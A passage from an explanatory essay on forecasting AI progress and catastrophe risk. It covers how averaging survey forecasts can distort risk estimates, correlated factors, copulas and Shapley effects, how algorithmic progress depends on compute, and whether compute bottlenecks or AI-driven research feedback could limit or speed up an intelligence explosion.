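Bates's survey shows the same thing. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65 per cent. Bates also took the arithmetic mean of the answers to each of the six questions and calculated that these means multiply to 9.74 per cent. The small difference comes from random sampling and missing answers.

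So the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent comes from changes in the type of average used, and doesn't show that accounting for uncertainty lowers the probability of catastrophe. The averages in the table are geometric means of the odds. Replacing them with arithmetic means lowers the product from 18.7 to 9.7 per cent before any simulation. The rest of the fall comes from reporting the geometric mean of the simulated results instead of their arithmetic mean.

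If the simulated results are possible values of the risk, the overall probability of a catastrophe is their arithmetic mean. Five per cent of the results are 50 per cent or higher, and these alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, so the overall probability can't be 1.6 per cent.

Bates tentatively defended the geometric mean as a good default for combining different people's forecasts, but considered the full distribution more important than any average. The distribution could matter to a funder, who could choose very different precautions if research showed that the risk was 1 per cent rather than 50 per cent. But this requires the low results to correspond to something researchers could discover, and many of them may only reflect how the computer combined different people's opinions.

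### The objection that the premises are correlated

One reader objected that each person's answers probably come from a single view of AI. Suppose an optimist gives each of the six steps a probability of 10 per cent, and a pessimist gives each 99 per cent. Multiplying the six steps gives a risk of one in a million for the optimist and 94 per cent for the pessimist, so someone who trusts them equally should put the risk at 47 per cent. If each step is instead drawn at random from the two people's answers, most draws mix those answers in a way that neither person would accept. Only one draw in 64 takes all six answers from the pessimist, and the average risk is 2.6 per cent.

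Bates called this the strongest argument against applying the method to AI risk, and the essay had already listed correlated premises as a weakness. But Bates replied that nobody had made a strong theoretical case that particular premises were closely correlated. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would explain, but most of the correlation involved the question about how hard it is to build AI with the intended goals. When Bates merged closely related steps, very low results became somewhat less common but still occurred.

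This reply understates the problem, because six steps make 15 pairs, and many small correlations can add up. Another reader proposed a better test: multiply each person's own six answers together, then average the products across people.

| | Answers drawn separately | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |

Keeping the answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean. Bates thought this suggested that the method could be roughly halving the result, and considered that tolerable when the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

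That is a fair defence of the claim that many of the respondents' answers imply a low risk, since the geometric mean is still only 2.3 per cent. But it doesn't support the headline figure, because the survey's overall probability, with each person given equal weight, is about 17 per cent. This is more than ten times the headline figure and close to the Future Fund's original 15 per cent. The 17 per cent is also doubtful as an estimate of the risk, because the respondents were volunteers from communities that already took AI risk seriously.

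### Estimating the common cause

When a forecaster can identify why several errors move together, the best remedy is to make that cause a separate variable. The outsider in the data centre example did this by calculating the chance of success once for a competent company and once for an incompetent one.

The same approach works for quantities. Suppose three growth rates all come from one company's published figures, which may be exaggerated. The forecaster draws the degree of exaggeration, corrects all three rates by that amount, and then adds a separate error to each.

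In the example with three factors, suppose the common cause accounts for half the variance of each factor's logarithm. If it pushes all three in the same direction, each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and the forecaster knows the product to within a factor of 14.7. Learning the cause would narrow this to a factor of 3.8. Learning one of the factors exactly would narrow it to about 4.7, since it would also reveal something about the other two. The forecaster couldn't tell from a correlation coefficient alone that checking the company's figures would be most useful.

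### Rank correlations and copulas

If the cause is unclear, the forecaster can specify the correlation directly. One way to judge it is to imagine learning that one factor is three times its median, and ask how much the median of the other would change. For two equally uncertain lognormal factors, a correlation of 0.5 means the second median should rise by a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.7, and a correlation of zero means it should stay the same.

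Simulation software often uses rank correlation, which compares the order of values instead of their sizes. In Iman and Conover's method, the computer draws values for each factor separately, generates a set of correlated scores, and then rearranges the draws so that their ranks match those of the scores. This changes how high and low values are paired across factors but keeps each factor's distribution exactly the same. Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* explains that the scores come from a bell curve because this produces natural-looking, elliptical clouds of points. Using the ranks directly produced clouds that were pinched in the middle and fanned out at the ends.

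The correlations also have to be compatible with one another. If the correlation between factors A and B is 0.9, and so is the correlation between B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Three factors can't all have pairwise correlations below −0.5, because two factors that both move against the third tend to move together.

A copula describes more generally how the ranks of several factors are related. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes using copulas with Monte Carlo simulation to model AI risk. The paper also borrows distributions from similar phenomena, because there is little data on the harm AI has caused. A forecaster who borrows a distribution for each factor still has to justify how the simulation links the factors.

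The choice of copula matters most for extreme results. Suppose two factors have a rank correlation of 0.5. With the copula based on the bell curve, when one factor is in its top 1 per cent, there is about a 14 per cent chance that the other is too. If the factors instead have identical ranks half the time and are independent otherwise, their rank correlation is still 0.5, but the chance is just over 50 per cent. The second pattern is more plausible when one event, such as a war that stops chip exports, would push both factors to an extreme.

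### Finding which correlated factor matters

Correlation also complicates sensitivity analysis. Moving one factor in a tornado chart while holding a correlated one fixed tests combinations that may rarely occur. The forecaster can instead vary the correlated factors as a group. Suppose two of the three factors in the example have a correlation of 0.5 and the third is independent. Separate bars for the three factors would have the same length, but the correlated pair accounts for 75 per cent of the variance and the third factor for 25 per cent.

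The group's bar should show the range of the product of its two factors, which is a factor of 6.7 either way. Moving both factors to the ends of their ranges at once would give a factor of 9, which exaggerates the group's importance. If the factors in different groups are independent, Sobol indices for whole groups work the same way as indices for independent factors.

When the forecaster needs a figure for each factor within a group, first-order Sobol indices can be misleading. In the earlier forecast of effective compute, the indices for the logarithm were 4 per cent for compute and 96 per cent for algorithms. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the indices would be 40 and 97 per cent, which add up to 137. Learning either factor would then reveal something about the other, so the indices count the shared information twice.

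Shapley effects avoid this double counting. They are based on game theorist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. The forecaster imagines learning the factors' true values one at a time, records how much variance each removes, and averages each factor's reductions over every possible order.

| Order of learning | Removed by compute | Removed by algorithms |
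|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 40% | 60% |
| Algorithms first | 3% | 97% |
| Average (Shapley effect) | 22% | 78% |

Shapley effects always add up to 100 per cent. Ten factors can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so software usually samples the orders. Compute's effect rises from 4 to 22 per cent mainly because learning its value would help the forecaster estimate algorithms. The rise doesn't mean that changing compute in the world would have five times as much influence on the forecast. A quantity that isn't in the product can have a positive Shapley effect if it is correlated with one that is.

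### Reporting several correlations

Forecasters rarely have enough data to estimate a correlation precisely, so they should publish results for several plausible values. When one person has estimated three factors, results at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1 would show most of what a reader needs. When one factor is a residual, the range should include a strong negative correlation.

It also helps to calculate the correlation at which a decision would change. Suppose a company will buy insurance if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that its costs exceed ten times the median forecast. In the example with three factors, the chance passes 5 per cent at a correlation of about 0.23. The company then only has to decide whether the errors are more than weakly related, which they probably are if one person supplied all three estimates. It doesn't need to know whether the correlation is 0.4 or 0.6.

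## Allowing for factors that drive one another

A product of factors can fit past data well and still forecast badly when one factor departs from its trend. Suppose training compute has grown fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute has grown 15-fold. To estimate the effect of slower compute growth, a forecaster might lower the 5 and leave the 3 alone. This works only if algorithms would improve just as fast when compute grows more slowly. If they improve partly because compute grows, the 3 should fall too, and the forecast will be too high.

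### Halving the growth of compute

A simple way to include the dependence is to write the growth of algorithmic efficiency, in log points a year, as

g_A = a + b × g_C

Here g_C is the growth of compute, a is the progress that would happen even if compute stopped growing, and b is the extra progress that comes with each log point of compute growth. Effective compute then grows by a + (1 + b) × g_C.

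Many pairs of values for a and b fit a past in which compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take for three of these pairs. Halving compute growth means halving the logarithm of its yearly growth factor, which reduces growth from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year.

| How much algorithmic progress depends on compute growth | a | b | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves | Compute growth stops |
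|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of it | 1.10 | 0 | 2.6 years | 3.6 years | 6.3 years |
| Half of it | 0.55 | 0.34 | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 12.6 years |
| All of it | 0 | 0.68 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | never |

The rows give the same forecast as long as compute stays on its trend, so a good fit to past data doesn't favor any of them over the others. Halving compute growth lengthens the wait by about one year if algorithms are independent of compute and two and a half years if they are proportional to it.

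The dependence can also make a sensitivity analysis understate the effect of compute growth. A tornado chart that varies only compute growth shows the forecast rising by one log point for each log point of compute growth. If all algorithmic progress depends on compute, the true increase is 1.68 log points.

Compute could drive algorithmic progress both because some methods save more compute in larger training runs and because developers need compute for the experiments that lead to new methods.

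### Methods that save more at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested whether the gains from better methods depend on the size of the training run. They began with ablation experiments, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

Their model was a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. The biggest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the signals inside the network before each layer instead of after it. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) saved a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

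Multiplying these separate gains overstated their combined effect. For the improvements since the original Transformer, the predicted gain was a factor of 3.55, but the measured gain was only 1.33. With the switch to the Transformer included, the prediction was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the components of a network suit one another, so putting one old part into a modern design does more damage than the part's age alone would explain. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car.

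They then trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, using both the Transformer and the LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before it. The part of the prediction error that training can remove fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the compute an LSTM would need gives

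compute saved by the Transformer ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, so the size of the advantage depends on scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at one level of error and 29 times less at a lower one. The extrapolated advantage at the compute levels of 2017 is about 77 times. Undoing the later improvements to the Transformer changed its exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so those improvements seem to help about equally at every scale.

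Another gain came from changing how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" paper found that developers should increase data as fast as model size. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla recommendation makes almost no difference to a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 at 10²³. The calculation assumes that developers followed each recommendation while it was current, but nobody knows whether all of them did.

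The table combines these results at the compute level of 2023, which the paper takes to be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total in log points |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer (with Kaplan's division of compute) | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The two changes whose value grows with scale account for 88 per cent of the total gain. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for roughly the same period, which is 6.5 times the total here. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements could explain the difference, or the extrapolation could be wrong.

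The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without keeping that performance fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though many of those curves no longer match the experiments. In both tests the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain, so their dominance is better established than the size of the total. Researchers have also put much more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap between them.

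When an algorithm's efficiency advantage depends on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a larger model each year with the same modern design, a Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The design's efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because it is always twice as efficient. The 63 per cent growth comes from increasing compute rather than new algorithms, so it would stop if compute stopped growing.

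### Other evidence, and replies

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for scale dependence in models based on nanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every model for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each method needed to reach the same error.

| Method | Efficiency relative to baseline, 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
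|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The attention methods in the first two rows made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues expected this pattern from methods that need scale. They classed the other methods as independent of compute because those helped at both sizes, but the combined gain fell by almost half in the larger model. A forecaster who used 3.5 as a fixed multiplier would be wrong after model size had little more than doubled.

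The study is too small to support much more than that. It used only two model sizes, and its 50,000 training steps are about a twelfth of what full training of the larger model takes. Some of its numbers also conflict. Sparse attention reached a lower error than the baseline in the larger model, which should have given it an efficiency above 1 by the study's definition.

Josephson, whose team carried out this research, uses it to argue in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. If so, a shortage of compute would slow discovery as well as reduce the value of existing discoveries. A reply objects that a gain can grow predictably with scale, in which case researchers could identify it from a series of small runs, even if it did nothing useful in any of them. In the LSTM experiments, for example,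 the difference in slope showed up in models that took little compute to train.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Steve Byrnes uses the MIT results to explain why Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. He imagines that developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and make no other algorithmic changes until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as training runs get larger, a method like that of Ho and colleagues would record a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those years, or about 39 per cent a year, even though no algorithm had improved. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He says he wrote the post quickly and is not an expert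 on the subject.

His other explanation is double counting. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60 per cent of their top speed. It buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers the figure to 40 per cent. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring it back to 60. The 1.5-fold improvement is real, but it only makes up for the loss from adding chips. A forecaster who counts all the new chips as compute and then multiplies by 1.5 for algorithms overstates the result by half.

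As a check, Byrnes compared GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a program that matches it for $73. He splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware and 8 for better data. Because he chose these numbers to reach the known total, they show that his account is possible but are not independent evidence for it.

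One commenter doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would make the mistake, because their data include models of different sizes from the same years. If later models of the same size performed no better, the method should find no algorithmic progress. The commenter conceded that the results are very noisy because compute rises so closely with time in the data. Another commenter listed about fifteen newer techniques that the MIT experiments had not tested. Gundlach replied that the paper covers only the period up to 2023, and most of the listed techniques came later.

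In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, largely accepts the argument about scale, but he calls the extrapolation heroic and warns against relying on one paper. He thinks improved data explains the recent gains better than scale-dependent methods do, because training compute grew little.

Causation can also run from algorithms to compute. A developer with better methods may attract more money and train larger models. Ho's 2024 estimate did not allow for such differences in skill, so some of the gains it attributed to size could have come from skill. Ho reports an estimate by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of algorithmic growth up to nine times slower.

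### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker turn the dependence on experiments into a forecasting formula in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute developers use for experiments. The first equation rests on the assumption that effective compute determines the time horizon. In the second, λ measures how much faster algorithms improve when developers have more compute for experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

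Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In log points, this means β × g_A = λ × g_E, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Algorithms therefore improve steadily only while experimental compute keeps growing. If it stopped growing, progress would fade over time, because each new idea would still be harder to find than the last. In the bottom row of the earlier table, by contrast, progress stops at once.

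If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.45 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. Each log point of compute growth then adds about 0.89 log points to the horizon, and almost half of that comes through better algorithms. Halving compute growth halves the growth of the horizon. With the same numbers but independent algorithms, it would cut that growth by only 26 per cent.

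The model treats compute as the only input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Leaving out staff therefore changes the result little, at least while compute grows much faster than staff numbers.

The researchers tested the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. A straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families, explained 91 per cent of the variation in time horizons within each group of results. Adjusting for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data raised this to 95 per cent. The researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of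 measuring them directly.

This is decent evidence for the first equation, but it doesn't test the second. Comparing models trained with the same algorithms can't tell us whether more compute leads to better algorithms, so the claim that slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress rests on an assumption about how research works. Steady growth in both compute and horizons doesn't settle the question either, because we would see the same pattern if algorithms improved independently of compute.

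Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth has slowed.

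The straight line fitted less well for the largest models, where extra compute seemed to bring smaller gains. Allowing for this lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. The dates are best read as an illustration, since they depend on one company's old spending plans, but what they show about the shape of the delay applies to any forecast that includes a slowdown.

The recent gains that came without much growth in training compute are consistent with the model, because experimental compute could have grown in the meantime. But they show that forecasters need to distinguish a slowdown in training compute from a slowdown in experimental compute. If a law capped the size of training runs but not experiments, research could continue, though developers couldn't get the full value of the best new methods if those methods help mainly in larger runs. A chip shortage would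 restrict both experiments and training, which is the case Whitfill and colleagues model.

### What share of progress came from compute?

When a quantity is a pure product of factors, each factor has a single, definite share of its past growth, measured in log points. Ho and colleagues' chart of effective compute from 2014 to 2023 shows physical compute growing about 17-million-fold and algorithmic efficiency 22,000-fold. Compute therefore supplied 62 per cent of the growth in log points, which they describe as slightly under two-thirds. They warn that they never directly observed an algorithmic gain as large as 10,000-fold.

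When factors interact, there may be no single answer to how much each one matters. Suppose a developer increases compute 100-fold and also adopts a design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 in small runs and 8 in large ones. Effective compute rises 800-fold, but the credit each change gets depends on which one the forecaster counts first. The design is credited with a factor of 8 if it is counted after the compute increase, but only 2 if it is counted before.

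| Order | Gain credited to compute | Gain credited to the design | Compute's share in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 100 times | 8 times | 69% |
| Design first | 400 times | 2 times | 90% |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley) | 200 times | 4 times | 79% |

Both orders describe the same history. The developer's gain would have been 8 times smaller without the new design and 400 times smaller without the extra compute. Multiplying these two factors gives 3,200, which is four times the actual gain, because the part of the gain that needed both changes is counted twice.

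The Shapley method divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened under different conditions. Someone who wants to know the effect of a past limit on compute needs the 400, because the average of 200 would understate it by half.

Ho and colleagues also used the Shapley method to explain why later language models predict text better than earlier ones. Their formula adds the error from limited model size to the error from limited data, so the factors interact even though each improves at a steady rate. They compared pairs of models, including the ones below.

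| Pair of models | Larger models | More data | More efficient use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| 2016 LSTM to 2018 Transformer | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

Across the pairs, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the fall in prediction error to compute, meaning larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. These figures differ from the 62 per cent above partly because that calculation divides the growth in effective compute, while the Shapley method here divides the fall in prediction error. The shares also depend on which models the comparison starts and ends with. Ho and colleagues offer the figures only as illustrations, because the figures are based on central estimates from a formula with uncertain inputs.

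In the formula, algorithms improve over time regardless of compute. If growth in compute made possible the experiments behind those improvements, some of the progress attributed to algorithms is also due to compute, and dividing up the fitted formula can't show how much. It is also hard to determine from the data, because developers introduced better algorithms and larger runs at the same time.

A commenter on Byrnes's post gives a more recent example of the same difficulty. Developers now use a form of reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The training method and the collections of problems are useless without each other, so the resulting progress can't be divided between them, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its length and its width.

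For a forecast, it is usually better to ask how a specific change would affect progress than what share of progress each factor caused. For example, a forecaster can estimate what would happen to progress over the next three years if compute growth halved, once they state how algorithms would respond. Even if compute caused two-thirds of progress, halving its growth wouldn't necessarily cut progress by a third.

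### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems do part of the research, better algorithms also make those systems better researchers. The yearly multiplier for algorithms then depends on how good the algorithms already are. Suppose algorithmic efficiency now takes six months to double, and a forecast needs ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain.

| How long each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
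|---|---|
| One sixth less than the one before | 2.5 years |
| The same as the one before | 5 years |
| A quarter more than the one before | 17 years |

A forecast with a constant multiplier gives five years in every case. If each doubling takes a sixth less time than the last, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only three years. Unlimited growth in three years is impossible, so something outside the formula would have to slow progress before then.

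Progress speeds up or slows down depending on the strength of the feedback, f. This is the product of the elasticities around the loop. If a 10 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI research about 5 per cent more productive, and research that is 10 per cent more productive eventually makes algorithms about 8 per cent better, f is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. When f is below 1, growth settles at

g_A = g₀ / (1 − f)

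where g₀ is the growth that other inputs, such as compute and human researchers, would produce without feedback. If g₀ is 1.10 log points, a threefold gain each year, then feedback of 0.5 doubles the log points and makes the gain ninefold. At 0.75, it becomes 81-fold. A small error in f matters much more when f is close to 1, and from 1 upwards there is no steady rate for growth to settle at.

These high rates take time to build up, and they still depend on g₀. With feedback below 1, halving the growth of all outside inputs halves the growth of algorithms, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. With feedback above 1, progress could accelerate even if those inputs stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues exclude that case by assuming only compute limits research, which makes their model unsuitable once AI labour can replace much of that compute.

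If AI did all the research and its output rose in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, f would equal the ratio λ/β. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of this ratio lie on both sides of 1. The value for OpenAI, 0.95, is close to the threshold and applies when compute and researchers grow together. In the version of the model that includes staff, researchers account for about two-thirds of the research input. If AI multiplied only the researchers while compute stayed fixed, f would be 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, and progress would gradually slow.

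That result depends on an uncertain rate. The ratio λ/β is the past growth of algorithms divided by the past growth of research inputs, and Epoch AI notes that existing estimates assumed algorithms improved only threefold a year. If the true rate were tenfold, the ratio would be 2.1 times higher, rising from 0.64 to about 1.3. Scale-dependent methods would lower the ratio, because researchers with fixed compute could not get the gains that need larger runs. Tadepalli's simulation has the same problem, since small changes to one growth rate decided its outcome.

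METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of the nine economists who wrote the paper of the same name, also recommends splitting the feedback into separate effects. They consider the speedup in algorithmic progress from more capable models the most uncertain effect, and they call their own parameter estimates very loose. Shortages of data, compute or experiments could end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

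The note also avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because people disagree about what it means. Some use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, including an f of 0.1, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to keep growth accelerating. A forecaster who gives a probability for recursive self-improvement should therefore say how strong the feedback must be to count.

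AI tools already help researchers write code and run experiments, so a recent trend in algorithmic efficiency includes some feedback. A forecaster who uses that trend as the starting growth rate g₀ and then divides by 1 − f counts that feedback twice. To avoid this, the forecaster can estimate g₀ from a period before AI helped much with research, or estimate today's feedback and remove it from the trend first.

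## Recognising when multiplication is the wrong operation

When we multiply factors, we assume that a large enough gain in one makes up for any shortfall in another. This assumption is false when the inputs are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other. A bakery with one oven can hire ten times as many bakers, but it can't bake more bread than the oven holds.

### The elasticity of substitution

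Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For two inputs with equal weights, each measured relative to its present level, the function is

Y = (½ X₁^r + ½ X₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a firm that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing power to researchers by σ per cent.

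As σ approaches 1, the function approaches a product, √(X₁ × X₂), where the square root ensures that doubling both inputs doubles output. As σ approaches 0, output approaches the smaller of the two inputs. At σ = 0.5, r is −1, so raising one input tenfold multiplies output by 1 / (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 1), or about 1.8.

| σ | Output if one input rises 10-fold | 100-fold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
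| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, raising one input can never multiply output by more than 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which gives the last column.

For small changes, a product is usually good enough. If one input rises by 10 per cent, output rises by 4.9 per cent when σ is 1 and by 4.8 per cent when it is 0.5. If both inputs rise tenfold, output rises tenfold whatever σ is. A product can therefore fit data from a period when the inputs grew together and still give bad forecasts once one input grows much faster than the other.

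### Compute and researchers

AI research needs both researchers and compute for experiments. Once AI can do the researchers' work, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers may not be able to run many more experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the conditions under which AI progress could still accelerate without limit.

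If σ is above 1, AI researchers can stand in for experiments, and progress explodes if the ratio λ/β from the previous section is greater than 1. If σ is exactly 1, the same test applies after multiplying the ratio by labour's share of the research input, as in the calculation that gave 0.64. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress could explode only if each improvement in algorithms made the next improvement of the same percentage easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

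To estimate σ, they used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They tested how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers close substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, and counted how many experiments of that size the company could afford. This gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make the two inputs perfect complements.

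An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and a company's compute per researcher rises 50-fold. Compute per researcher has risen by a larger factor than its relative price has fallen, so σ is ln 50 / ln 10, or 1.7. But suppose the largest training run also grows 100-fold. An experiment as large as the largest run now costs ten times as much as before, and the company can afford half as many per researcher. The tenfold price rise has only halved the number of these experiments per researcher, so σ is ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.3.

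The choice between these two measures depends on whether small experiments are informative enough. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, so the change is evidence against the 2.58. But the data behind the −0.10 are worse. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, and assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the −0.10 badly wrong.

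The first estimate also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards (standard error 0.67), and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. This might not matter much in practice, because with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow research effort to rise more than 250-fold before reaching its ceiling, compared with only a doubling at 0.5.

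A thought experiment on the Alignment Forum's page for *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* challenges the use of a low elasticity over such long ranges. In it, AI companies have their present staff, but their only computer is a person with an abacus. Someone who applied a low elasticity from there could conclude that modern chips would make progress only about four times faster, which is the maximum speedup when σ is two thirds and the inputs have equal weights. The compute available for experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the number of researchers by three or four. A CES function fitted to one year's mix of inputs may therefore be a poor guide to a very different mix.

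Researchers may also find ways around a shortage of compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that two obstacles would slow progress but have plausible workarounds: fixed compute limits the number of experiments, and each new model takes months to train. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, for example, AI would ease the bottleneck if it were better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

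A forecast with only two inputs can also leave out the input that is scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks.

### The limits of Hulten's theorem

The US electricity industry and the retailer Walmart each have sales worth about 3 per cent of GDP. By Hulten's theorem, the same small loss of productivity in either would do the same damage to the economy. David Baqaee uses this comparison in an essay for the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021) to explain why the theorem fails for large changes. Electricity's share of spending would rise sharply if it became scarce, because people have few alternatives, while Walmart's share would fall if it became less efficient, because shoppers would go elsewhere.

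*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended Hulten's theorem to allow for these changing shares, which almost tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. AI that makes a task cheaper has the opposite effect if the task and the rest of the economy are complements. The task's share of spending shrinks as its cost falls, so each further saving is worth less.

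For a group of tasks that starts with a share s of all costs, and whose cost falls to a fraction c of its old level, the CES version of the productivity gain is

new TFP / old TFP = (1 − s + s × c^(1−σ))^(−1/(1−σ))

The table applies this to tasks that make up 10 per cent of costs.

| Fall in the tasks' cost | Share × percentage saving | TFP gain, σ near 0 | TFP gain, σ = 0.5 | TFP gain, σ near 1 | Tasks' final share of costs, σ = 0.5 |
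|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 20.8% | 58.5% | 1.1% |

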